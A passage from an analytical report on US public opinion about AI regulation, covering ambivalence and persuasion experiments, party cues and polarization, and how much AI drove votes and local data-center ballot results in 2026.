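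On a seven-point scale, ambivalent students moved 0.66 points towards the majority on traffic, while the others moved 0.30. On diesel, the ambivalent students moved 0.11 points away from the majority, while the others moved 0.15 towards it. Cavazza and Butera conclude that ambivalence can help people resist persuasion. An ambivalent person can agree with the group by voicing the side of their attitude that fits, without changing the rest.

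A second experiment with 106 students supported this interpretation, but only among the 37 who were most concerned with how they came across to others. In that group, ambivalent students moved more on traffic (2.10 points, compared with 0.29 for less ambivalent students) but less on diesel (0.15, compared with 0.65).

The evidence for resistance is weaker than the evidence for agreement. Both groups' views on diesel barely changed in the first experiment, and the second experiment's result is based on a few dozen people. Ambivalent students may also have connected the two subjects less closely, in which case changing their view of one would not change their view of the other, even without resistance.

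Still, the experiments help explain why research on ambivalence and persuasion seems inconsistent. Most studies measure only people's answers to the question the message addressed, and ambivalent people can easily change those answers a lot. Results also depend on the message. Maio and colleagues found that ambivalent people were more persuaded only when the arguments were strong, and Philip Broemer found in 2002 that they were more persuaded only when health messages were framed negatively. Both sides of the AI debate can meet those conditions, since one can warn of accidents and the other of delayed medicines.

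A campaign against AI rules might therefore lower the share of ambivalent people who say they want "more regulation" while barely changing their views on testing or incident reporting. A pollster could find out only by asking about several related policies before and after the campaign.

### What messages about AI have done

The experiments so far have tested messages about AI, and they address messages about regulation only indirectly. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans. They preregistered it, publishing their predictions and methods beforehand. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one short text citing either a scientist or a news report.

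The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and cleaner power. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

| Question | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|
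| AI will affect the environment positively | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both texts strongly affected beliefs about AI and the environment, but their effects on support for regulation were only about a fifth as large. Support for regulation averaged 41.7 in the control group, so people who had just read good news about AI still averaged about 37, well on the side of stricter rules.

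The evidence that the positive text lowered support for regulation is weak, although Brodeur and colleagues summarise it as having done so. Support fell by 4.2 points, but if the text had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The version that cited a news report met that threshold, with a fall of 6.0 points. The version that cited a scientist did not clearly lower support, although the source generally made little difference. The evidence that the negative text raised support was stronger.

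The two texts differed in topic as well as tone. The positive one was about buildings and the other was about AI in general, which may be why the positive text had such a large effect on support for heating and cooling subsidies. The question was also about environmental rules for AI companies, not safety regulation.

People who read any of the texts also rated themselves less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about four to five points on average. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many had never tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its energy savings. If so, the texts gave people new considerations on a subject they had hardly thought about, and a message about a more familiar benefit or danger of AI might have less effect.

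In May 2024, other researchers had about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described risks in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the favourable article improved beliefs about AI's effects by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one worsened them by 0.80.

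The favourable article did not lower the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI, but the unfavourable article raised it by 0.21 points. This is 3.5% of the scale's range, compared with 2% to 3% for the effects in Brodeur's experiment.

Both experiments fit the view that people judge AI and its regulation separately. If people wanted rules only because they disliked AI, making them like AI more should have considerably reduced their support for the rules. The results also suggest that opponents of regulation will gain little by advertising AI's benefits. They would have to argue against the rules directly, and neither experiment tested such arguments.

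Neither study reported results for ambivalent people. Suppose that a third of Brodeur's participants were ambivalent, that their starting support was average, and that the positive text affected nobody else. Their support would have had to fall by nearly 13 points, from about 42 to 29, to produce the average fall of 4.2 points. Even on that extreme assumption, the typical ambivalent person would still have favoured stricter regulation after reading the text.

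### Catastrophe, jobs and children

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. People who want AI regulated disagree about which dangers to stress, and these results are evidence against the fear that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms such as bias or fraud.

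The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* discusses these experiments and takes its title from the general lesson it draws. Arguments on the same side of the debate over regulation need not compete. A person who already wants rules because of cloned voices can also come to fear losing control of AI, which adds a second reason to want them.

Some warnings may still work better than others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

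The study ranked six message themes, but it had no control group and didn't measure attitudes before and after. It shows which messages people preferred, but not whether any of them raised support for regulation. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research aims to find people who will respond to messages about AI risk and take action.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also suggest a problem with the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore make people more worried about AI without making them want a law, and any law they did want might cover retraining instead of safety tests. The researchers did not report whether ambivalent people ranked the messages differently.

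### Why a single message overstates lasting change

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone reads the message, hears no reply to it and answers questions minutes later. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded the fastest 5% of participants in each group and anyone who could not say what the study was about. Excluding them makes the effect of reading easier to measure, but outside an experiment voters can skip an article or turn off an advertisement. If a message moved its readers by six points but reached only a third of people, public opinion would move by two points.

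Voters also hear opposing arguments. In experiments that Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, people who read equally strong arguments for and against a proposal had much the same opinions as people who read neither. When one argument was stronger, opinions tended to move toward it, even if people saw the weaker one more often. So an experiment that presents only one side is a better guide to opinion when the other side is silent than to opinion in a contested campaign.

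Chong and Druckman later found that when people heard opposing messages weeks apart, the more recent one often had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. For AI, a burst of advertising just before a vote could therefore influence voters more than the same advertising spread over a year, if the other side had no time to answer.

How quickly effects fade depends on the kind of message. In a field experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week later. The effects of newspaper opinion articles lasted longer in experiments by Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, published in 2018. About half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and most of that remained after a month. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues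 reported in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with an AI system remained after a month.

Such conversations can have unusually large effects at first. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI changed attitudes by ten percentage points or more. If a ten-point change faded at the rates Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about four points would remain a month later.

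A campaign can try to offset fading by repeating its message. Suppose a weekly message moves opinion by four points and half of any effect disappears each week. The total effect is six points after the second message, seven after the third, and almost eight after eight weeks. It can never exceed eight, because at that level each new message only replaces the effect lost since the last one.

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations may overstate the total effect, since people who have already heard an argument may respond less the next time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which prolonged covert persuasion by AI did little to change people's politics. Political views in general may be harder to change than opinions about a new technology, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects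 on views of AI regulation.

The effect of messages in favour of regulation fades as well. If supporters stopped making their case, support raised by a frightening article would probably fall back to roughly its earlier level.

### How many people would have to change their minds

In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, 12% wanted less, and 22% gave neither answer. Support would fall to exactly half the public if a net 16 points, about a quarter of all supporters, moved from support to neutral.

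Opponents would need a far larger shift to take the lead. Supporters are ahead by 54 percentage points, and each point that moves directly from support to opposition narrows the gap by two, so a 27-point shift would only produce a tie at 39% each.

| What changes | More regulation | Less regulation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (October 2026) | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 17 points move from "more" to "neither" | 49% | 12% | 39% |
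| 28 points cross from "more" to "less" | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| 55 points move from "more" to "neither" | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| All of "neither" and 17 points of "more" move to "less" | 49% | 51% | 0% |

People with mixed feelings could end majority support for more regulation, but they could not put opponents ahead by themselves. In the same poll, 26% said they were equally hopeful and anxious about AI. If 66% of them wanted more regulation, like the public as a whole, they supplied about 17 of the 66 points. The majority would disappear only if all of those supporters stopped supporting more regulation. Even if they all switched to opposing it, supporters would still lead by 49% to 29%.

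The mixed answer is only a rough measure of ambivalence, but by this calculation a message would have to win over an entire quarter of the public, or else many of the people who are mainly anxious about AI.

The measured effects are much smaller. If the answers in Brodeur's experiment were spread evenly along the 200-point scale, the 4.2-point fall after good news about AI would move about 2% of people past any given point, and the 6.0-point fall would move 3%. The true share could be higher if many people were close to changing sides. In a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, one-sentence messages about AI, some with pictures, changed support for developing it by only one to three percentage points.

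A ten-point effect from a conversation with an AI system is much closer to 17 points, but it would lower national support by ten points only if everyone had that conversation and nobody heard the other side. If half the public had it, support would fall by five points at first, and about two points of that drop would remain after a month.

Majority support for a particular bill may be easier to undo. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models and 23% opposed it. A loss of ten points would end that majority, and opponents would lead if more than 18 points switched from support to opposition. One well-timed campaign might end the majority, but it probably wouldn't put opponents ahead.

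In the same poll, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. That difference is several times larger than the effect of any message described here. Opponents of a strict bill may therefore not need to persuade people that it is bad. A company might do best by agreeing that AI needs rules and proposing a milder bill that people prefer.

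## Party loyalty and the chance that AI rules become a partisan issue

Majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters want more regulation of AI, but members of Congress are now divided over it largely by party. Voters often follow their party's leaders, especially on subjects they know little about. If they did so on AI, national support for regulation could stay above 50% even after most Republicans stopped supporting it.

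### How voters follow leaders

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argues that political leaders supply many of the considerations people draw on when they answer survey questions. A leader's message first has to reach people, which depends mostly on how closely they follow politics. They then have to accept it. People tend to reject messages that clash with their loyalties and values, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They often notice it because of a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leaders stand.

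People who pay attention to politics therefore hear more messages, but they are also better at rejecting those from the other side. Suppose only Republican leaders argue that AI safety rules will help China take the lead. The figures below are invented.

| Attention to politics | Hear the argument | Republican hearers who accept it | All Republicans persuaded | Democratic hearers who accept it | All Democrats persuaded |
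|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 48% | 40% | 24% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

Republicans are more likely to be persuaded by the argument the more attention they pay. The share of Democrats persuaded is highest among those who pay a moderate amount of attention, who often hear the argument but do not always recognise it as a Republican one.

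If Democratic leaders made the same argument, attentive Democrats would have no partisan reason to reject it, and the most attentive people in both parties would move together. When leaders disagree, attentive partisans move apart because they accept their own side's messages and reject the other side's. Zaller found both patterns in opinion about the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than less attentive people did. By 1970 leaders had split, and attentive liberals had mostly turned against the war while attentive conservatives had not.

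People with mixed considerations can be swayed most by a party cue, if they hear it. In the earlier model, where people answer from three considerations recalled at random, someone with six considerations for regulation and four against says yes 67% of the time. If party leaders gave that person three new reasons against it, the figure would fall to 44%. Given the same three reasons, someone who started with nine for and one against would still say yes 80% of the time.

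### What experiments show about party cues

People judge the same words differently depending on who says them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which Paul Hanel and colleagues showed sayings unrelated to party politics to Democrats and Republicans. Both groups agreed with a saying more when they thought a politician from their own party had said it, and less when they thought one from the other party had.

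In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump took a liberal position on an issue and told others that he took a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so. This supports the idea that people follow cues most when they have little other information.

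A cue from the other party can also turn people against a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) varied which party backed an invented trade agreement and found that support fell when people's own party opposed it or the rival party supported it. *Affect or Ideology*, an early working paper, reports that people who felt much colder towards the other party than towards their own reacted most strongly against its cues. A Democrat who campaigns loudly for AI safety rules could therefore reduce Republican support for those rules.

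In *The Ambivalent Partisan* (2012), Howard Lavine and colleagues found that people who were torn about their own party relied less on its cues. Mixed feelings about an issue work differently. A voter who is torn about AI but trusts her party might readily follow its position on AI. If she also had doubts about the party, she would be more likely to examine the bill itself.

Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested why party cues matter much more in some settings than in others. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect on it. General support for "more regulation" should therefore be easier for party leaders to shift than support for a safety test that voters understand.

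Open conflict between the parties seems to make party cues stronger. James Druckman and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who read that the parties were far apart on an issue followed their own party even when its argument was weak, while those who read that the parties were not far apart followed the stronger argument. But cues in experiments are often simpler and clearer than those in real news stories, which mostly have modest effects on policy opinions.

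### Climate change and background checks

American opinion on climate change shows how far a shared concern can split along party lines. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap tracked Gallup surveys that asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats who said yes | Republicans who said yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | about 70% | about 29% | 41 points |

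The parties' leaders were once closer on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for an international climate treaty, which many Republicans and industry groups attacked. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that debate. National opinion had hardly changed, but Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and Republicans away from it.

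The gap between Republican and Democratic voters on climate change kept growing even though Republican leaders disagreed among themselves. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, wanted a legal cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Gallup asked people about a fact, which they can accept without wanting a law.

Support for background checks on gun buyers has lasted much better. In 2013, 85% of Americans told Pew that they favoured checks on private sales and sales at gun shows, with little difference between the parties. By 2021 a gap had opened, but 92% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans still favoured them, even though few issues divide the parties' leaders as sharply as gun control. Background checks are also easy to understand, which fits what Tappin and McKay found about policy information. Mandatory safety tests for AI could have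 the same advantage.

Despite agreement among voters, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate in April 2013, winning 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

### Where Democrats and Republicans stand on AI

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. In October, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation.

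A 13-point gap between two majorities is modest, and whether it will grow matters more. The next table lists questions that pollsters have asked at least twice. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Opinion | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
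| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Feb–Mar 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| | Jun–Jul 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg) | Feb–Mar 2026 | 57% | 39% |
| | Jun–Jul 2026 | 69% | 54% |

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans' concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' concern rose by five. The shift also appears in a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

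The change in confidence in the government probably has more to do with who runs it than with AI. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, and each party's supporters trusted the government more when their own party held the White House. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found a partisan gap in confidence in AI companies that had not existed two years earlier. That gap is harder to explain by the change of president alone, though some company leaders have become closely associated with Trump.

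The partisan gap on regulation itself did not widen between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys. It was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, and both Republicans and Democrats became more likely to say that the government had done too little. Each survey included only about 500 Republicans and 650 Democrats, so the surveys could have missed a change of several points. They were also only four months apart, while the partisan gap on climate took about a decade to grow by 30 points.

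The gap also depends on the question. In Vanderbilt's March 2026 poll, support for regulating AI was slightly higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Annenberg's gap may be wider than in these two polls because asking whether the government has done "too little" invites people to judge the Trump administration as well as to say what they want.

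### When the parties had little to say

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 adults in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024. At the time, party leaders in these countries had taken no strong positions on AI and rarely mentioned it in their platforms or social media posts. But 64% of respondents who read no political statement said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it.

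The other participants read a statement by an invented politician who promised to promote AI because it would create jobs, to protect workers because AI would destroy jobs, or, in a balanced version, to do both. The table shows the difference in percentage points from people who read nothing.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | −2.6 | −3.0 |
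| Worried | +6.7 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |

The statements brought people's views closer together. The optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Results were similar in all three countries and on the left and right. Battiston and colleagues suggest this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject, since it gave them little chance to rally one side against the other.

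In Zaller's account, people reject a message when they can tell it comes from the other side, but the experiment's invented politician had no party. The experiment therefore shows how voters respond to political arguments about AI before the parties take sides, but not after. The arguments were also about jobs and the economy, and voters might respond differently to arguments about safety rules.

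About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. With perhaps 700 to 900 people left in each group, they could have missed an effect half the size of the original one. Still, one statement from one politician evidently does not do much, since a party line influences people through repetition.

### What has changed since 2024

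Congress was still treating AI as a shared problem in 2024, when all 24 members of a House task force, half from each party, endorsed its 85 recommendations. In 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans appeared generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical, while under 15% of each party appeared to hold the opposite view. Anusha Mathur, who sorted the members, calls the method subjective, but she would have to have misjudged many of them to erase a difference that large.

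Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, draw on a survey of 129 state legislators and on laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022 to explain why agreement on AI became harder. At first, AI wasn't associated with either party, and supporters could present a bill as being about insurance pricing, say, and avoid subjects such as policing on which the parties already disagreed. Agreement became harder once legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it, lobbyists became better organised, and AI became tied to issues already associated with one party. By this account, safety regulation is more likely to divide the parties than the modest early laws were, because binding rules revive their disagreement about the size of government.

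Mentioning Trump already affects opinion on data centers, a subject closely related to AI rules. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,093 adults in January 2026. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024, 49% supported building more data centers in the United States when the question did not mention Trump, but only 28% did when it described a push by Trump to build data centers to develop AI models. Among people undecided about the midterm elections, support fell from 36% to 15%.

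The second question mentioned AI as well as Trump, so his name may not account for the whole drop. Even so, the 21-point drop is several times larger than the effects of the articles about AI's benefits and risks described earlier. The drop occurred among voters who dislike Trump, so it is weak evidence of whether his supporters would follow him.

Local data centers are a better test of that because Trump has promoted them. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition still rose by 15 points in four months, slightly more than Democratic opposition did. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, which covers a Politico poll, instead reports that opposition had grown faster among Democrats, with 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters against a data center within three miles of home. In both cases, many Republicans disagreed with the president about something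 that might affect their electricity bills. AI safety rules affect daily life less visibly, so voters may rely more on leaders to tell them what is at stake.

### Divisions inside the parties

Republican leaders have not agreed on a position on AI rules for voters to follow. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and that the administration has clashed with Republicans in Utah over a safety bill. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI regulation, and Tech Brew (2025) describes a populist wing of the party increasingly at odds with its allies in Silicon Valley.

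Trump's support for overriding state AI laws has not won over most of his voters. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes the idea, 43% of Trump voters were against blocking state AI regulation, 25% were for it, and 32% were unsure (*New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations*). A clearer party line could most easily sway the unsure voters.

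Democrats are more united but not wholly comfortable as critics of AI. After Mathur asked members of Congress to check their classifications, about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". Other Democrats see an opportunity, and Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats are making anxiety about AI a theme of the next presidential race. That could keep Democratic voters supportive of AI rules while making Republicans more suspicious of them.

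Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. If Lavine and colleagues are right, those doubts should make some voters less willing to follow a party line.

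Competition with China could give Republican leaders an argument against strict AI safety laws that their voters would accept. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to reduce that risk by slowing down if it meant falling behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. A voter can fear AI and still want to keep the lead, so a leader could turn that voter against a strict safety law without denying that AI is dangerous.

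Republican support for regulation has been steady, but it may not last. Trump took a hands-off approach from the start of his second term in January 2025, yet 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation in October 2026. They may have heard his position and rejected it, or many may never have heard it, since AI has ranked low among voters' priorities. Pollsters could find out by comparing Republicans who follow politics closely with those who do not. If those who follow politics closely were much less supportive of regulation, Zaller's account would predict a wider party gap as AI received more coverage.

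The parties seem more likely to split over how strict the rules should be, and over competition with China, than over whether AI needs any rules. The experience of climate change policy suggests that disagreement among Republican leaders would not be enough to prevent a larger split. On AI, however, Republican voters have so far been moving towards regulation, or at least not away from it.

Even a partisan split as large as the one over climate change would have little effect on national support for regulation. Navigator's figures roughly fit a public that is 45% Democratic, 45% Republican and 10% independent. In the second row below, each party's support for regulation changes by as much as its answers about global warming did between 2001 and 2010.

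| More regulation of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 56% | 66% |
| After a climate-sized split | 84% | 41% | 56% | 62% |
| Only Republicans change, until the majority is gone | 74% | 25% | 56% | 50% |

If AI regulation split the parties as much as climate change has, more than six in ten Americans would still want it, but most Republican voters no longer would. Republican senators would then have less reason to support it, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

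## Whether opinion about AI turns into votes and other action

A majority that never acts on its opinion puts little pressure on legislators. Studies of diet, exercise and smoking suggest that people with mixed feelings act on their attitudes somewhat less than others do. For AI regulation, the bigger obstacle seems to be that most supporters care more about other issues. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but a Republican pollster found that AI drove only 1% of votes.

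### How ambivalence weakens the link to behaviour

Psychologists describe the link between attitude and behaviour as a slope, the increase in a behaviour for each extra point of favourable attitude. Suppose people who rate exercise 6 out of 7 work out four days a week, and people who rate it 3 work out one day a week. The slope is one day per point. If people with mixed feelings differ by only a day and a half over the same three points, their slope is half as steep, and their behaviour is harder to predict from their attitudes.

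A flatter slope means that ambivalent people's behavior varies less with their attitudes. Ambivalent people who like exercise do less of it than others who like it just as much, but those who dislike it may do more than others who dislike it equally. If the same holds for AI regulation, ambivalence would make both supporters and opponents less likely to act on their views.

In the first of two studies published in 2000, Armitage and Conner found that attitudes to a low-fat diet predicted people's later intentions and eating better when those attitudes were less ambivalent. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 1,714 school students in Shanghai. The students answered three questionnaires, about two weeks apart. The first covered their attitudes to exercise and how torn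 they felt about it, the second their exercise plans for the next month, and the third how much they exercised in their free time.

Each extra point of favourable attitude went with about 0.67 points more intention to exercise among students with low ambivalence, 0.58 among those with average ambivalence and 0.49 among those with high ambivalence. The link was about 27% weaker at high ambivalence than at low, but even highly ambivalent students intended to exercise much more if their attitude was favourable.

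Han and colleagues call the effect modest. The students reported their own exercise. The researchers did not measure exercise at the start, so part of the pattern may come from active students who stayed active. The study also cannot show that feeling torn caused the weaker link. For example, too much homework might make a student feel torn about exercise and also keep them from planning any.

### When thoughts and feelings differ

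Ambivalence may not be the main thing that weakens the link between attitudes and action. Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, separated people's thoughts about a behaviour (such as whether it is harmful or beneficial) from their feelings about it (such as whether it is unpleasant or pleasant). They defined inconsistency as the size of the gap between the two. They counted people as ambivalent only if their thoughts and feelings fell on opposite sides of neutral, which is narrower than the usual measure of ambivalence.

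Someone who thinks a low-fat diet is very beneficial but finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant is inconsistent but not ambivalent, while someone who thinks it is beneficial but hates it is both inconsistent and ambivalent.

The table shows how strongly overall attitude predicted later behaviour for people with low, average and high inconsistency. The units differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. The smoking figures show how much each extra point of favourable attitude multiplied the odds of a positive breath test a year later, so 1 would mean no link.

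| Behaviour | Participants | Low inconsistency | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a low-fat diet | 136 adults | 2.94 | 1.49 | 0.04 |
| Physical activity | 909 adults | 0.149 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| Smoking (odds) | 4,933 adolescents | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

Inconsistency flattened the slope for all three behaviours and for a fourth, eating fruit and vegetables. For diet, the link vanished among people whose thoughts and feelings differed most. Among the individual behaviours, ambivalence on its own had a clear effect only for physical activity, but it also had one when the researchers combined the studies. When they tested the two together, only inconsistency still flattened the slope.

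The result is somewhat uncertain because the two measures overlap heavily, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. In the study of physical activity, the effect of inconsistency was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for how active people had been before. The breath test for smoking was also crude. Its cutoff was so low that it classed 63% of the teenagers as smokers, although 76% had said a year earlier that they had never smoked.

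If Conner and colleagues are right, polls about AI have been missing an important measure, the strength of people's feelings. A voter may think mandatory safety tests are an excellent idea but feel almost nothing about them. That voter would score low on any measure of ambivalence but might still do very little for the cause. Pollsters could check for this by asking people how wise a safety law would be and, separately, how strongly they feel about it.

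### From exercise to elections

These studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect in politics than for its size. People who like exercise can simply exercise, but people who want safety tests for AI can usually vote only for a candidate who also has positions on taxes, abortion and much else. Exercise also benefits the person who does it, whereas a single vote or letter hardly ever changes a law. So even someone with a firm, one-sided attitude to AI rules may not act on it.

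Someone who is torn about AI, as Elena is, may still sign a petition for safety tests. Mixed feelings must also be about the tests themselves to stop someone from signing.

Getting people to act can also require different methods from changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

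The researchers tested several AI models and sets of instructions, and found no sign that the versions that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was .05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and .18 across eight in the second.

The experiments compared so few versions that only a strong correlation (about .5 in the first and .7 in the second) would have been distinguishable from chance, so they could have missed a moderate one. Two other findings add to the evidence that changing attitudes and winning signatures are separate effects. Instructing the AI to give people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to win signatures. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from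 people who already supported it.

If AI policy works the same way, campaigners for safety rules could mobilise the 66% who already want more regulation, and giving them more information may not be the best way to do it. But the researchers paid their participants, and signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a meeting or changing one's vote.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

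AI has risen quickly up the public's list of priorities from a very low start. In December 2025, 7% of Americans told Navigator Research that it was among their top five issues. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, which put AI level with crime and taxes. Jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%) were still far ahead, and inflation was even higher.

Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October, so the main change was in how much people cared. The election itself may have caused part of that increase. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), industry-backed groups made AI more visible to voters by spending heavily to influence the debate.

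Fewer than a third of the people who want more AI regulation put AI among their top five issues, even assuming that everyone who ranks it that high wants more regulation. This low priority is probably a greater barrier to action than ambivalence, which flattened the slope by only about a quarter among the Shanghai students, although the two figures measure different things.

Ranking AI in the top five is also a weak commitment, since a voter who ranks it fifth may well vote on the first issue. After the midterms, the polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that AI came last, at 1%, according to Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan. But when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug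 companies.

The 1% may understate AI's influence. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill could tell a pollster that the cost of living drove their vote. In August, Cygnal itself listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress. That is possible, but a party can gain from many grievances at once, and no poll described here isolates the effect of this one.

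### One question or many

The local ballot measures produced a far clearer result. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require review of certain developments. Voters had also chosen limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

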